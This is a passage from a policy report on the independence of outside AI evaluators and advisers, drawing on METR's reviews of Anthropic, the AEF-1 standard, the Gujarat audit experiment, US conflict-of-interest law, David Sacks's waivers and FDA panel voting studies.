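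METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted from the public version more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers can't assume the worst about the missing evidence, as they could in Milgrom's persuasion game, because a company would want to hide useful research methods from its rivals even if they didn't make it look bad. A government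 reviewer could avoid this problem by insisting on the full version.

### Why some in Washington distrust the evaluators

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading developers. Critics also object to the evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on catastrophic AI risks. The investigation of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face drew particular attention. One of its lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, the former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left for METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation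 ended.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside from an audit, and that METR also has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw.

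These complaints are about biases in different directions. An evaluator whose donors fear an AI catastrophe may lean towards alarming findings, while one who has friends at a developer, or wants a job there, may lean towards reassuring ones. These biases won't fully cancel out, and an official reading a report can't easily tell which was stronger. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold is modest evidence that friendship didn't determine the result, but it doesn't address the suspicion that METR exaggerates risks.

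Using outside evaluators also has problems. Curi reports that companies such as the defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients, and that Elon Musk suggested having American and Chinese developers review each other's models. A rival's engineers would have the expertise and a bias opposite to the developer's, a combination that Krishna and Morgan's result supports. But they would also see the model they are trying to beat, and in a security review they might work for the country the control targets.

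### The forum's conditions for independence

Evaluators have tried to answer such doubts with common rules. Transluce's *Governance* describes the AI Evaluator Forum as a network of twelve organisations that Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs. In December 2025 the forum issued AEF-1, a standard with a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR staff contributed to the standard, which METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes as covering independence, access and transparency.

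The AI Evaluator Forum followed this in September 2026 with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. More than 100 people signed it, including the former NSA official Vinh Nguyen. The letter calls for evaluators to work inside every leading developer and cites AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms. The table combines the main provisions of AEF-1 and the letter.

| Subject | Condition | Document |
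|---|---|---|
| Control | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | AEF-1 |
| Ownership | The evaluator discloses any stake that the developer's competitors hold in it | AEF-1 |
| Employment | The checklist asks whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor | AEF-1 |
| Funding | No payment that depends on the findings, no other significant business with the developer, and funding secure enough to survive an unflattering report | Letter |
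| Access | The same as the developer's own senior staff have for comparable work, except for customers' sensitive data | Letter |
| Publication | The evaluator has full editorial control; the developer gets a limited time to request redactions, and only for reasons such as security, privacy or trade secrets | Letter |

Accenture's work for Anthropic seems to fail the letter's funding condition, because the two companies do other significant business together. The condition allows a developer to pay an evaluator a flat fee, and nothing in the table prevents a developer from choosing which evaluator to admit.

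### Bak-Coleman's objections

The computational social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman published two critiques of the forum within a week. The first, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, while staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the oil industry's overseers had similar backers, and applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy: whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would trust the assessment materially less.

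METR's donor list, for example, includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Most of that fund's money has come from Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who led an early investment round in Anthropic. Tallinn has also warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, so it is hard to guess which way the grants would push an evaluator, if at all. A donor with a stake also has less influence than a client who decides whether to hire the evaluator again, but a reader would still want to know about the connection.

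People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. The result was a second and more damaging critique, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which goes through the standard looking for gaps:

- The employment question covers only jobs held at the time of the evaluation. It misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, has authors disclose interests from the previous 48 months.
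- A competitor could control an evaluator. OpenAI could finance the organisation that assesses Anthropic, for example, and AEF-1 would require disclosure of a stake but wouldn't forbid the arrangement.
- The checklist has no question that would catch an evaluator who had given shares in the developer to a sister.
- Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- An evaluator may soften a report in the hope of being invited back, and AEF-1 has no remedy for this.

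Bak-Coleman supports the first two points with real cases. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic in the autumn was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't list that job. Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026, had received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. Public announcements don't show whether Anthropic still has the stake or any control over Goodfire.

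The job talks reflect worse on the checklist than on METR's honesty, since Bak-Coleman learned of them from METR's disclosures. But disclosure is a weak remedy for a conflict that METR could have avoided by taking one person off the team. The forum could fix most of these gaps by adding a few questions and a rule on recusal. Those changes would not fix the last gap, because an evaluator that works inside a company by invitation will always have some reason to keep the company happy.

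### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested what happens when an auditor no longer needs to please the company it audits (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required a yearly environmental audit of factories with a high potential for pollution. Each factory chose and paid its auditor.

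The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and studied 473 factories. They randomly chose 233 to go under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed several things at once:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
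3. Technical teams returned to a random sample of factories soon afterwards and repeated the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit on particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit.

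Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some of them also audited factories in the comparison group, where they kept reporting false results. The difference therefore came from the rules rather than from differences between the auditors.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the factories' emissions vary). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator could cut off a factory's water and electricity or close it.

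### What carries over to AI

As far as anyone knows, few factories in Gujarat had to offer their auditors money for a false reading, because they could hire a different auditor the following year. The forum's ban on payments that depend on the findings would therefore have done little there, and it still lets AI developers choose their evaluators. Exporters of H200 chips also choose the laboratory that tests their shipments.

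Two proposals would take some of this power away. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls for AI companies to pay into a common fund, which would stop a developer from paying its evaluator directly. But the first money would come through the companies' own industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, because developers now either test their models themselves or select the outsiders who do. This is closer to the Gujarat design, especially if the clearinghouse also assigned the evaluators.

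Repeat measurements should work well for AI. If the developer keeps the tested version of a model available, a second team can run the same tasks on it and compare the logs. The second team doesn't need to repeat every test. If it repeats a random fifth of them, an evaluator who falsifies ten results has only about an 11 percent chance of going undetected (0.8 to the tenth power).

Random assignment is harder to arrange for AI models. Gujarat had dozens of licensed auditors who could all measure soot in a chimney by the same method. Only a handful of organisations can properly test a leading AI model, and they aren't interchangeable, because one specialises in biology and another in loss of control. If only three evaluators were qualified, a developer would soon know them all, and each would know that it would test that developer's models again. Choosing among three at random is still better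 than letting the developer choose, and steady funding from a clearinghouse might increase the number of qualified evaluators.

Honest mistakes are also more common in AI testing than in the Gujarat audits. The Gujarat auditors mostly knew the right answer and wrote down a different one, so better incentives were enough. An AI evaluator with perfect incentives may still miss a model's ability by using the wrong prompts or tools.

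The biggest difference between the Gujarat audits and AI evaluations is legal power. A factory in Gujarat had to admit the auditor, and the regulator could punish it for what the auditor found. AI developers admit evaluators voluntarily, decide how much to show them and can end the arrangement. Paying evaluators from a shared fund wouldn't change that. A government could make access a condition of something the developer needs, such as an export licence, and let someone other than the developer choose the evaluator.

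### National laboratories and federally funded centres

Private evaluators can at best assess capability, because most of their staff lack the clearances needed to judge military relevance. The United States has a group of semi-public institutions whose staff hold these clearances.

Universities, non-profits and companies run federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) under contract to do long-term technical work for government departments. Examples include Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers nuclear weapons for the Energy Department, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which the Pentagon sponsors. Under federal procurement rules, a centre gets more access to sensitive government data and companies' proprietary data than an ordinary contractor does. In return, it must be free of organisational conflicts of interest and may not use what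 it learns to compete with private companies.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, wanted to use these centres for export controls. Its final report in 2021 found that the responsible departments lacked technical expertise, and recommended a network of existing FFRDCs and similar university centres to advise them on controls and foreign investment. The commission looked outside the companies for this advice even though industry was well represented among its members. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included Andy Jassy, who relayed Amazon's finding about Fable 5 to the Treasury Secretary five years after the report.

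Nguyen proposed a national security bridge in October 2026, and the Council on Foreign Relations article names the Software Engineering Institute as well as Sandia for it. The bridge would give such a centre a smaller job than the commission had in mind, because the industry's own body would still run the tests. A laboratory could do more, since its scientists could write a secret test, run it and explain to officials what the score would mean for a particular weapons programme, without involving anyone who lacks a clearance.

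This has some precedent with nuclear risks. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that oversees Sandia, on a filter to tell worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. According to the company, the filter was right 96 percent of the time in early tests.

The laboratories are less independent than the procurement rules suggest. Honeywell, which sells dual-use aerospace products, runs Sandia through a subsidiary. The laboratories are also customers of the companies they would assess. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on a Los Alamos supercomputer that uses Nvidia chips, for scientists there, at Sandia and at a third weapons laboratory. A federal department pays nearly all of each laboratory's budget, so laboratory managers may hesitate to contradict a finding that the administration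 favours. METR is less exposed to this political pressure.

The centres can pay more than BIS because they can hire outside the civil-service salary scale, but they can't match what a leading developer offers. A small permanent team might still be affordable, particularly if it borrowed specialists from universities for difficult cases.

How quickly outside evaluators can start depends on how well they have prepared. A new employee may wait many months for a clearance, by which time several new models will have come out. But a team that already had clearances, computers and a contract could have started comparing Fable 5 with other models on the day Amazon's report arrived. Anthropic had to make that comparison itself, after the government had acted.

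Like METR, a laboratory has no right to see an unreleased model. But if developers agreed to let contractors in, it could work for the Commerce Department's testing centre under the agreements they have already signed. Some developers may prefer a laboratory to a private evaluator because its staff face criminal penalties for leaking classified information and it has no competing product to improve. Others may worry that everything they show it will reach the intelligence agencies.

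Officials could divide the work between different kinds of outsiders. Private evaluators could run most of the capability tests, since they have the most practice with new models. A laboratory could repeat a random sample of those tests, as the technical teams did in Gujarat, and add the secret tests that bear on military relevance. An evaluator that went easy on a developer would then risk being contradicted by people the developer had neither chosen nor paid.

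## Conflict-of-interest rules and the record of drug advisory panels

Even if independent laboratories ran every test, officials would still want advice from people who have designed chips or trained models. Many of those people work for the companies affected or own shares in them. Two US laws govern how they can advise. One covers advisory committees, and the other makes it a crime for government employees to work on matters that affect their own finances. Nobody has measured how well these laws work for AI. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long asked panels of outside experts to vote on new drugs, and researchers have compared the votes with the members' financial ties.

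### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally applies when the President or an agency sets up or uses a committee with at least one member from outside the federal government, according to Marchsteiner's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. The text in GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* requires membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". It also calls for safeguards against improper influence by special interests or by the official who appoints the members. It sets no formula for balance, so agencies have considerable freedom in choosing members.

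As with BIS's committees, meetings are open by default, and officials can close the parts that deal with secrets. The agency must announce each meeting in advance unless the President decides otherwise for national security reasons, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022). The legal reference site PolicyRisk notes that an agency closing part of a meeting must explain why in writing, and that a committee with closed meetings must publish a summary of its work at least yearly. A panel on chip thresholds could therefore discuss intelligence in private and still leave some public record.

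Some committees are exempt from these rules. The act exempts the Central Intelligence Agency's committees, and the Director of National Intelligence can exempt committees of the Director's own office on security grounds. Congress can also exempt a committee by law, as it did in part for the Commerce Department's emerging technology committee. The act covers groups, so it doesn't apply to a chief executive who advises the President individually, as Jensen Huang did on chip exports.

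### Who has to step aside

The criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars government employees from participating personally and substantially in a "particular matter" in which they, their spouse, their minor child or an outside employer has a financial interest. OpenJurist's *18 USC 208* lists "the rendering of advice" among the forbidden activities, so the ban also covers employees who advise but don't vote.

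An employee with a disqualifying stake can sell it, step aside from the matter (recusal), or ask for a waiver. *18 U.S.C. § 208*, a guide from the Office of Government Ethics, describes two kinds of waiver:

- A (b)(1) waiver is open to any employee. The agency must find that the stake is too small to affect the integrity of the person's work.
- A (b)(3) waiver is only for temporary employees on advisory committees. The agency must certify that its need for the person outweighs the potential conflict, as Chan Robles' *5 C.F.R. Subpart C* sets out.

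The (b)(3) test is easier to meet where experts are scarce, as they are in AI, because an agency can grant the waiver even if the expert's stake is large. According to the ethics office's guide, agencies often waive the rule for general policy but keep the expert out of matters involving particular companies.

Whether the statute applies depends on how the agency appoints the adviser. *Advisory Committee Members*, also from the ethics office, explains that most members fall into one of two categories. A special government employee works for the government, paid or unpaid, for at most 130 days in any 365-day period, and must give their own best judgement on the government's behalf. A representative speaks for an outside group, such as an industry. Representatives are not government employees, so the statute does not cover them.

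An agency can avoid conflict-of-interest checks by classifying an expert as a representative. A 2004 memo from the Office of Government Ethics discusses an audit in which Congress's auditors found that some agencies had appointed people as representatives when they wanted those people's own expert judgement.

### One engineer under each status

Suppose an engineer at a chip company owns $400,000 of its shares. BIS asks a committee whether to raise the processing-speed threshold for exports to China. The change would let the company export one of its chips there without a license and would probably raise its share price by 5 percent, so she would gain $20,000.

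If she is a special government employee, she can't advise on the threshold while she holds the shares unless she gets a waiver. The threshold applies to every chip maker, but it still counts as a particular matter because it affects a small, identifiable group of companies. Ethics regulations make an exception for committee members whose only stake is their outside job, if the rule affects their employer in the same way as its competitors. Her salary alone might therefore be acceptable, but the exception doesn't cover shares.

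If she is a representative, she can argue for the higher threshold and vote on the committee's recommendation without selling anything. The other members know that she speaks for her employer, but they may never learn about the $400,000. Company members of BIS's technical advisory committees are representatives.

Representative status is reasonable when officials want to know how a threshold would affect the company's sales, since they expect the answer to reflect the company's interests. It is poorly suited to judging how much the chip would help a weapons laboratory. An official who later reads the committee's joint recommendation can't easily tell which parts came from someone with a stake in the outcome.

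### David Sacks's waivers

David Sacks advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency as an unpaid special government employee while remaining a partner in Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He took the post in January 2025. In September 2025, a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) questioned whether he was exceeding the 130-day limit for special government employees. Reuters reported that he left in March 2026, saying he had reached the end of his time in that status. He then became co-chair of the President's science council.

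The White House gave him two waivers, one for each industry.

| | Cryptocurrency | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | March 2025 | Posted online in June 2025 |
| Sold, or in the process of selling | Over $200 million held by Sacks and Craft, at least $85 million of it his | Stakes in Meta, Amazon, xAI and similar companies |
| Kept | 20 investments | 449 investments with ties to AI |

The counts of what he kept come from The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025). The AI waiver labelled only 11 of the 449 as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies, on the grounds that many of the software companies did not yet make material use of AI in their core business, though many probably would later. Both counts depend on how an AI company is defined. The newspaper included companies that merely advertise AI features,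 as many software firms now do, while the White House classed Palantir, which sells AI-powered automation, as ordinary software. The White House's narrow definition is hardest to defend for the 41 companies with "AI" in their names.

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, called David Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). The crypto waiver, a (b)(1) waiver, was justified partly on the grounds that his remaining shares in private crypto companies made up less than 3.8 percent of his investment assets. Loizos (2025), in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*, quotes Clark as saying that 3.8 percent means one thing for a law professor and another for Sacks. If his investments were worth $2 billion, roughly his estimated net worth,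 3.8 percent would be $76 million. Clark also objected that the waiver ignored how much a start-up stake could grow.

Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments and that the job had cost him money. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Warren quoted language from the crypto waiver that put the decision "within the sound discretion of the agency", here the White House. The law required the White House to consult the ethics office, and Warren wrote that it was unclear whether the office had supported the waiver.

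Sacks's work included chip exports. The New York Times reports that he argued for looser controls, struck a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, and joined Huang at the July 2025 meeting where Trump cleared Nvidia to sell to China again. His spokeswoman said that none of his holdings benefited from the Emirates deal. The newspaper argues mostly that he benefits indirectly, because spreading Nvidia's chips expands the AI industry and so helps the start-ups he owns. Section 208 covers only direct and predictable effects on a person's finances. Sacks may therefore have complied with the law while holding investments that gave him a reason to favour one side.

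Shontell (2025), in *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*, argues that the risk from Sacks's conflict of interest is probably worth taking to get an adviser who understands the technology, and quotes one of his billionaire supporters: "No conflict, no interest." The need for expertise is a good reason to consult someone like Sacks, but a weaker reason to waive the rule for hundreds of investments without publishing their value or the dates of the sales. Officials could have kept taking his advice on general AI policy while having him step aside from chip deals.

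### How drug panels vote

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States submits its evidence to the FDA, which often asks a panel of outside scientists for advice before it decides. The panels include an industry member who takes part in the discussion but has no vote. The FDA can also grant waivers that let people with financial ties serve as voting members.

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, used transcripts to record each member's declared ties and votes at all 221 meetings of the agency's drug panels from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73 percent of the meetings, but members stepped aside in only about 1 percent of cases.

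For the voting analysis, the researchers picked one yes-or-no question from each of 76 meetings about a specific product. They dropped unanimous votes and meetings where no member had a conflict of interest, since these can't show whether conflicted members vote differently. The table gives each group's likelihood of voting for the drug relative to that of members without such a tie, where 1 means no difference.

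| Member's tie | Meetings analysed | Relative likelihood of a favourable vote | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor | 11 | 0.74 | 0.39 to 1.39 |
| To a competitor | 18 | 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.28 |
| To either | 23 | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 |

The sponsor result is too uncertain to support any conclusion. Surprisingly, members with ties to a rival company were more likely to favour the drug. The researchers suggest that a tie to any drug company may indicate a generally favourable attitude to the industry. The FDA may also have screened out people with the strongest ties to sponsors before the meetings.

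The researchers also counted the votes again without the conflicted members. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but the outcome never changed. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that the agency's supporters took this as proof that its rules were working. The researchers, who belonged to the advocacy group Public Citizen, wanted members with large conflicts removed. They were not disinterested either, since Public Citizen had earlier threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure.

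Votes by members with conflicts of interest changed a panel's recommendations in at least one case. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, which the study did not cover, members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 percent of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56 percent for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members' votes, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

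### Ties to one company or to several

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It separated members tied only to the sponsor from those also tied to its competitors. It reports odds ratios, which compare the odds of a favourable vote by a member with ties to the odds for a member without them. The last column of the table converts these ratios into the probability of a favourable vote on a question where an untied member is equally likely to vote either way.

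| Member's tie | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

The figure for mixed ties may be smaller because a member who advises several competing companies has less reason to please any one of them. But 1.16 is not far from 1.49, and a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove there is no bias. The advisory board figure is the most striking. A member with a paid seat on one company's board has regular contact with its staff and a role in its plans, and an outside expert whom a single AI developer keeps on contract is in much the same position.

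### What the votes can't show

The drug studies show only that panel members' ties to companies are correlated with their votes, not that the ties influenced the votes, because the ties weren't assigned at random. A company may invite scientists onto its advisory board because they already like its drug, in which case they would have voted for it anyway. The Gujarat experiment, by contrast, assigned factories to its new audit rules at random.

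These findings also don't show which panel members were right. Experts with industry ties may know the drug better, and a favourable vote may be correct. Lurie and colleagues relied on what members declared, because the FDA refused to release the underlying forms. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes a later paper that disputed whether declared conflicts affect panel decisions at all.

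The size of the sums is another reason to be cautious about applying the results to AI. Among the consulting ties with a stated value, only 19 percent were worth more than $10,000. Senior staff at a chip company or AI developer can own shares worth hundreds of times that. A larger stake seems likely to have a larger effect, but neither study covered stakes of that size.

### Tighter rules and empty seats

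In 2007 Congress limited how many panel members could serve with waivers. According to Policy & Medicine, the cap was 13 percent of participating members a year, and the FDA lowered the largest financial interest eligible for a waiver from $100,000 to $50,000. Conflicts became much rarer on at least one panel. Khan and colleagues (2021) found in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug Advisory Committee meetings* that conflicted members cast about 33 percent of the panel's votes in 2001–2005, 8 percent in 2006–2010 and 10 percent in 2016–2020.

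FDA leaders complained that the limits made qualified experts hard to recruit and left seats vacant, and Congress removed the cap in 2012. Slow paperwork and modest pay may also have discouraged people, so the conflict rules probably don't explain every vacancy. Lurie and colleagues found that even before the cap, 7 of the 16 panels had conflicts in 20 percent of appearances or fewer, so some fields evidently had enough experts without conflicts, though others had fewer.

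Seats for the public don't guarantee a panel's independence. Kanter and Mankowitz note in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (2026) that the FDA has given less attention to panel members from patient and consumer groups, some of which take money from drug companies. An AI panel with public-interest seats would need to ask those members about their funders too.

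Screening panel members for conflicts of interest also does little good if officials stop consulting the panel. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* finds that the FDA usually followed its panels' advice between 2010 and 2021 but asked fewer of them to vote over time. When the two disagreed, the FDA was more often the one that favoured approval.

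### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act keeps independent experts and companies in separate bodies. Article 68 creates a scientific panel of up to 60 members to advise the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. Members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or models, and each must publish a declaration of interests. They help develop tests and can formally alert the office if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU.

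Companies have seats on the advisory forum, a separate body that also includes civil society groups and academics, so officials can hear from industry without confusing its views with the scientists' findings. The US engineer could sit on the forum but not the panel while she worked for a company that provides AI models.

Unlike a US export review, the panel has no part in deciding whether a chip would help a foreign army. The AI Act also doesn't cover AI used only for military or national security purposes. Nobody has yet compared the panel's advice with that of a panel that includes industry staff.

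### Which safeguards the evidence supports

Disclosure makes the other safeguards possible, but it does little by itself. In 2002 the FDA began requiring panel members to state the type and value of each conflict and whether it involved the sponsor or a competitor. Lurie and colleagues found that members then did so almost every time, but the rates of conflict and recusal hardly changed. The new rules didn't require members to name the competitor, and the share of conflicts in which they named it fell from 54 percent to 1 percent. An AI panel would have to specify exactly what members must disclose, including company names, dollar ranges and the dates of any sales.

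The evidence for balancing opposed interests is mixed. Pham-Kanter's result for members with ties on both sides is encouraging, and Krishna and Morgan's theory favours hearing experts with opposite biases. But FDA panel members with ties to competitors didn't tend to oppose the sponsor's drug. Officials who seat a rival company's engineer as a counterweight should check that the rival wants a different decision.

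Barring people with a close tie to one affected company from voting has more support. Lurie and colleagues' recount suggests that this would rarely have changed a panel's overall recommendation, so officials would lose little, though they might also gain little in an ordinary case. It would matter most in a close vote like the one on the painkillers. Excluding these people from the panel entirely is harder to justify, because the panel would also lose their knowledge.

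The engineer with $400,000 in shares could not have obtained a waiver under the FDA's $50,000 limit. She could still explain how the chip works and answer the panel members' questions, then leave before they discuss the threshold and vote.
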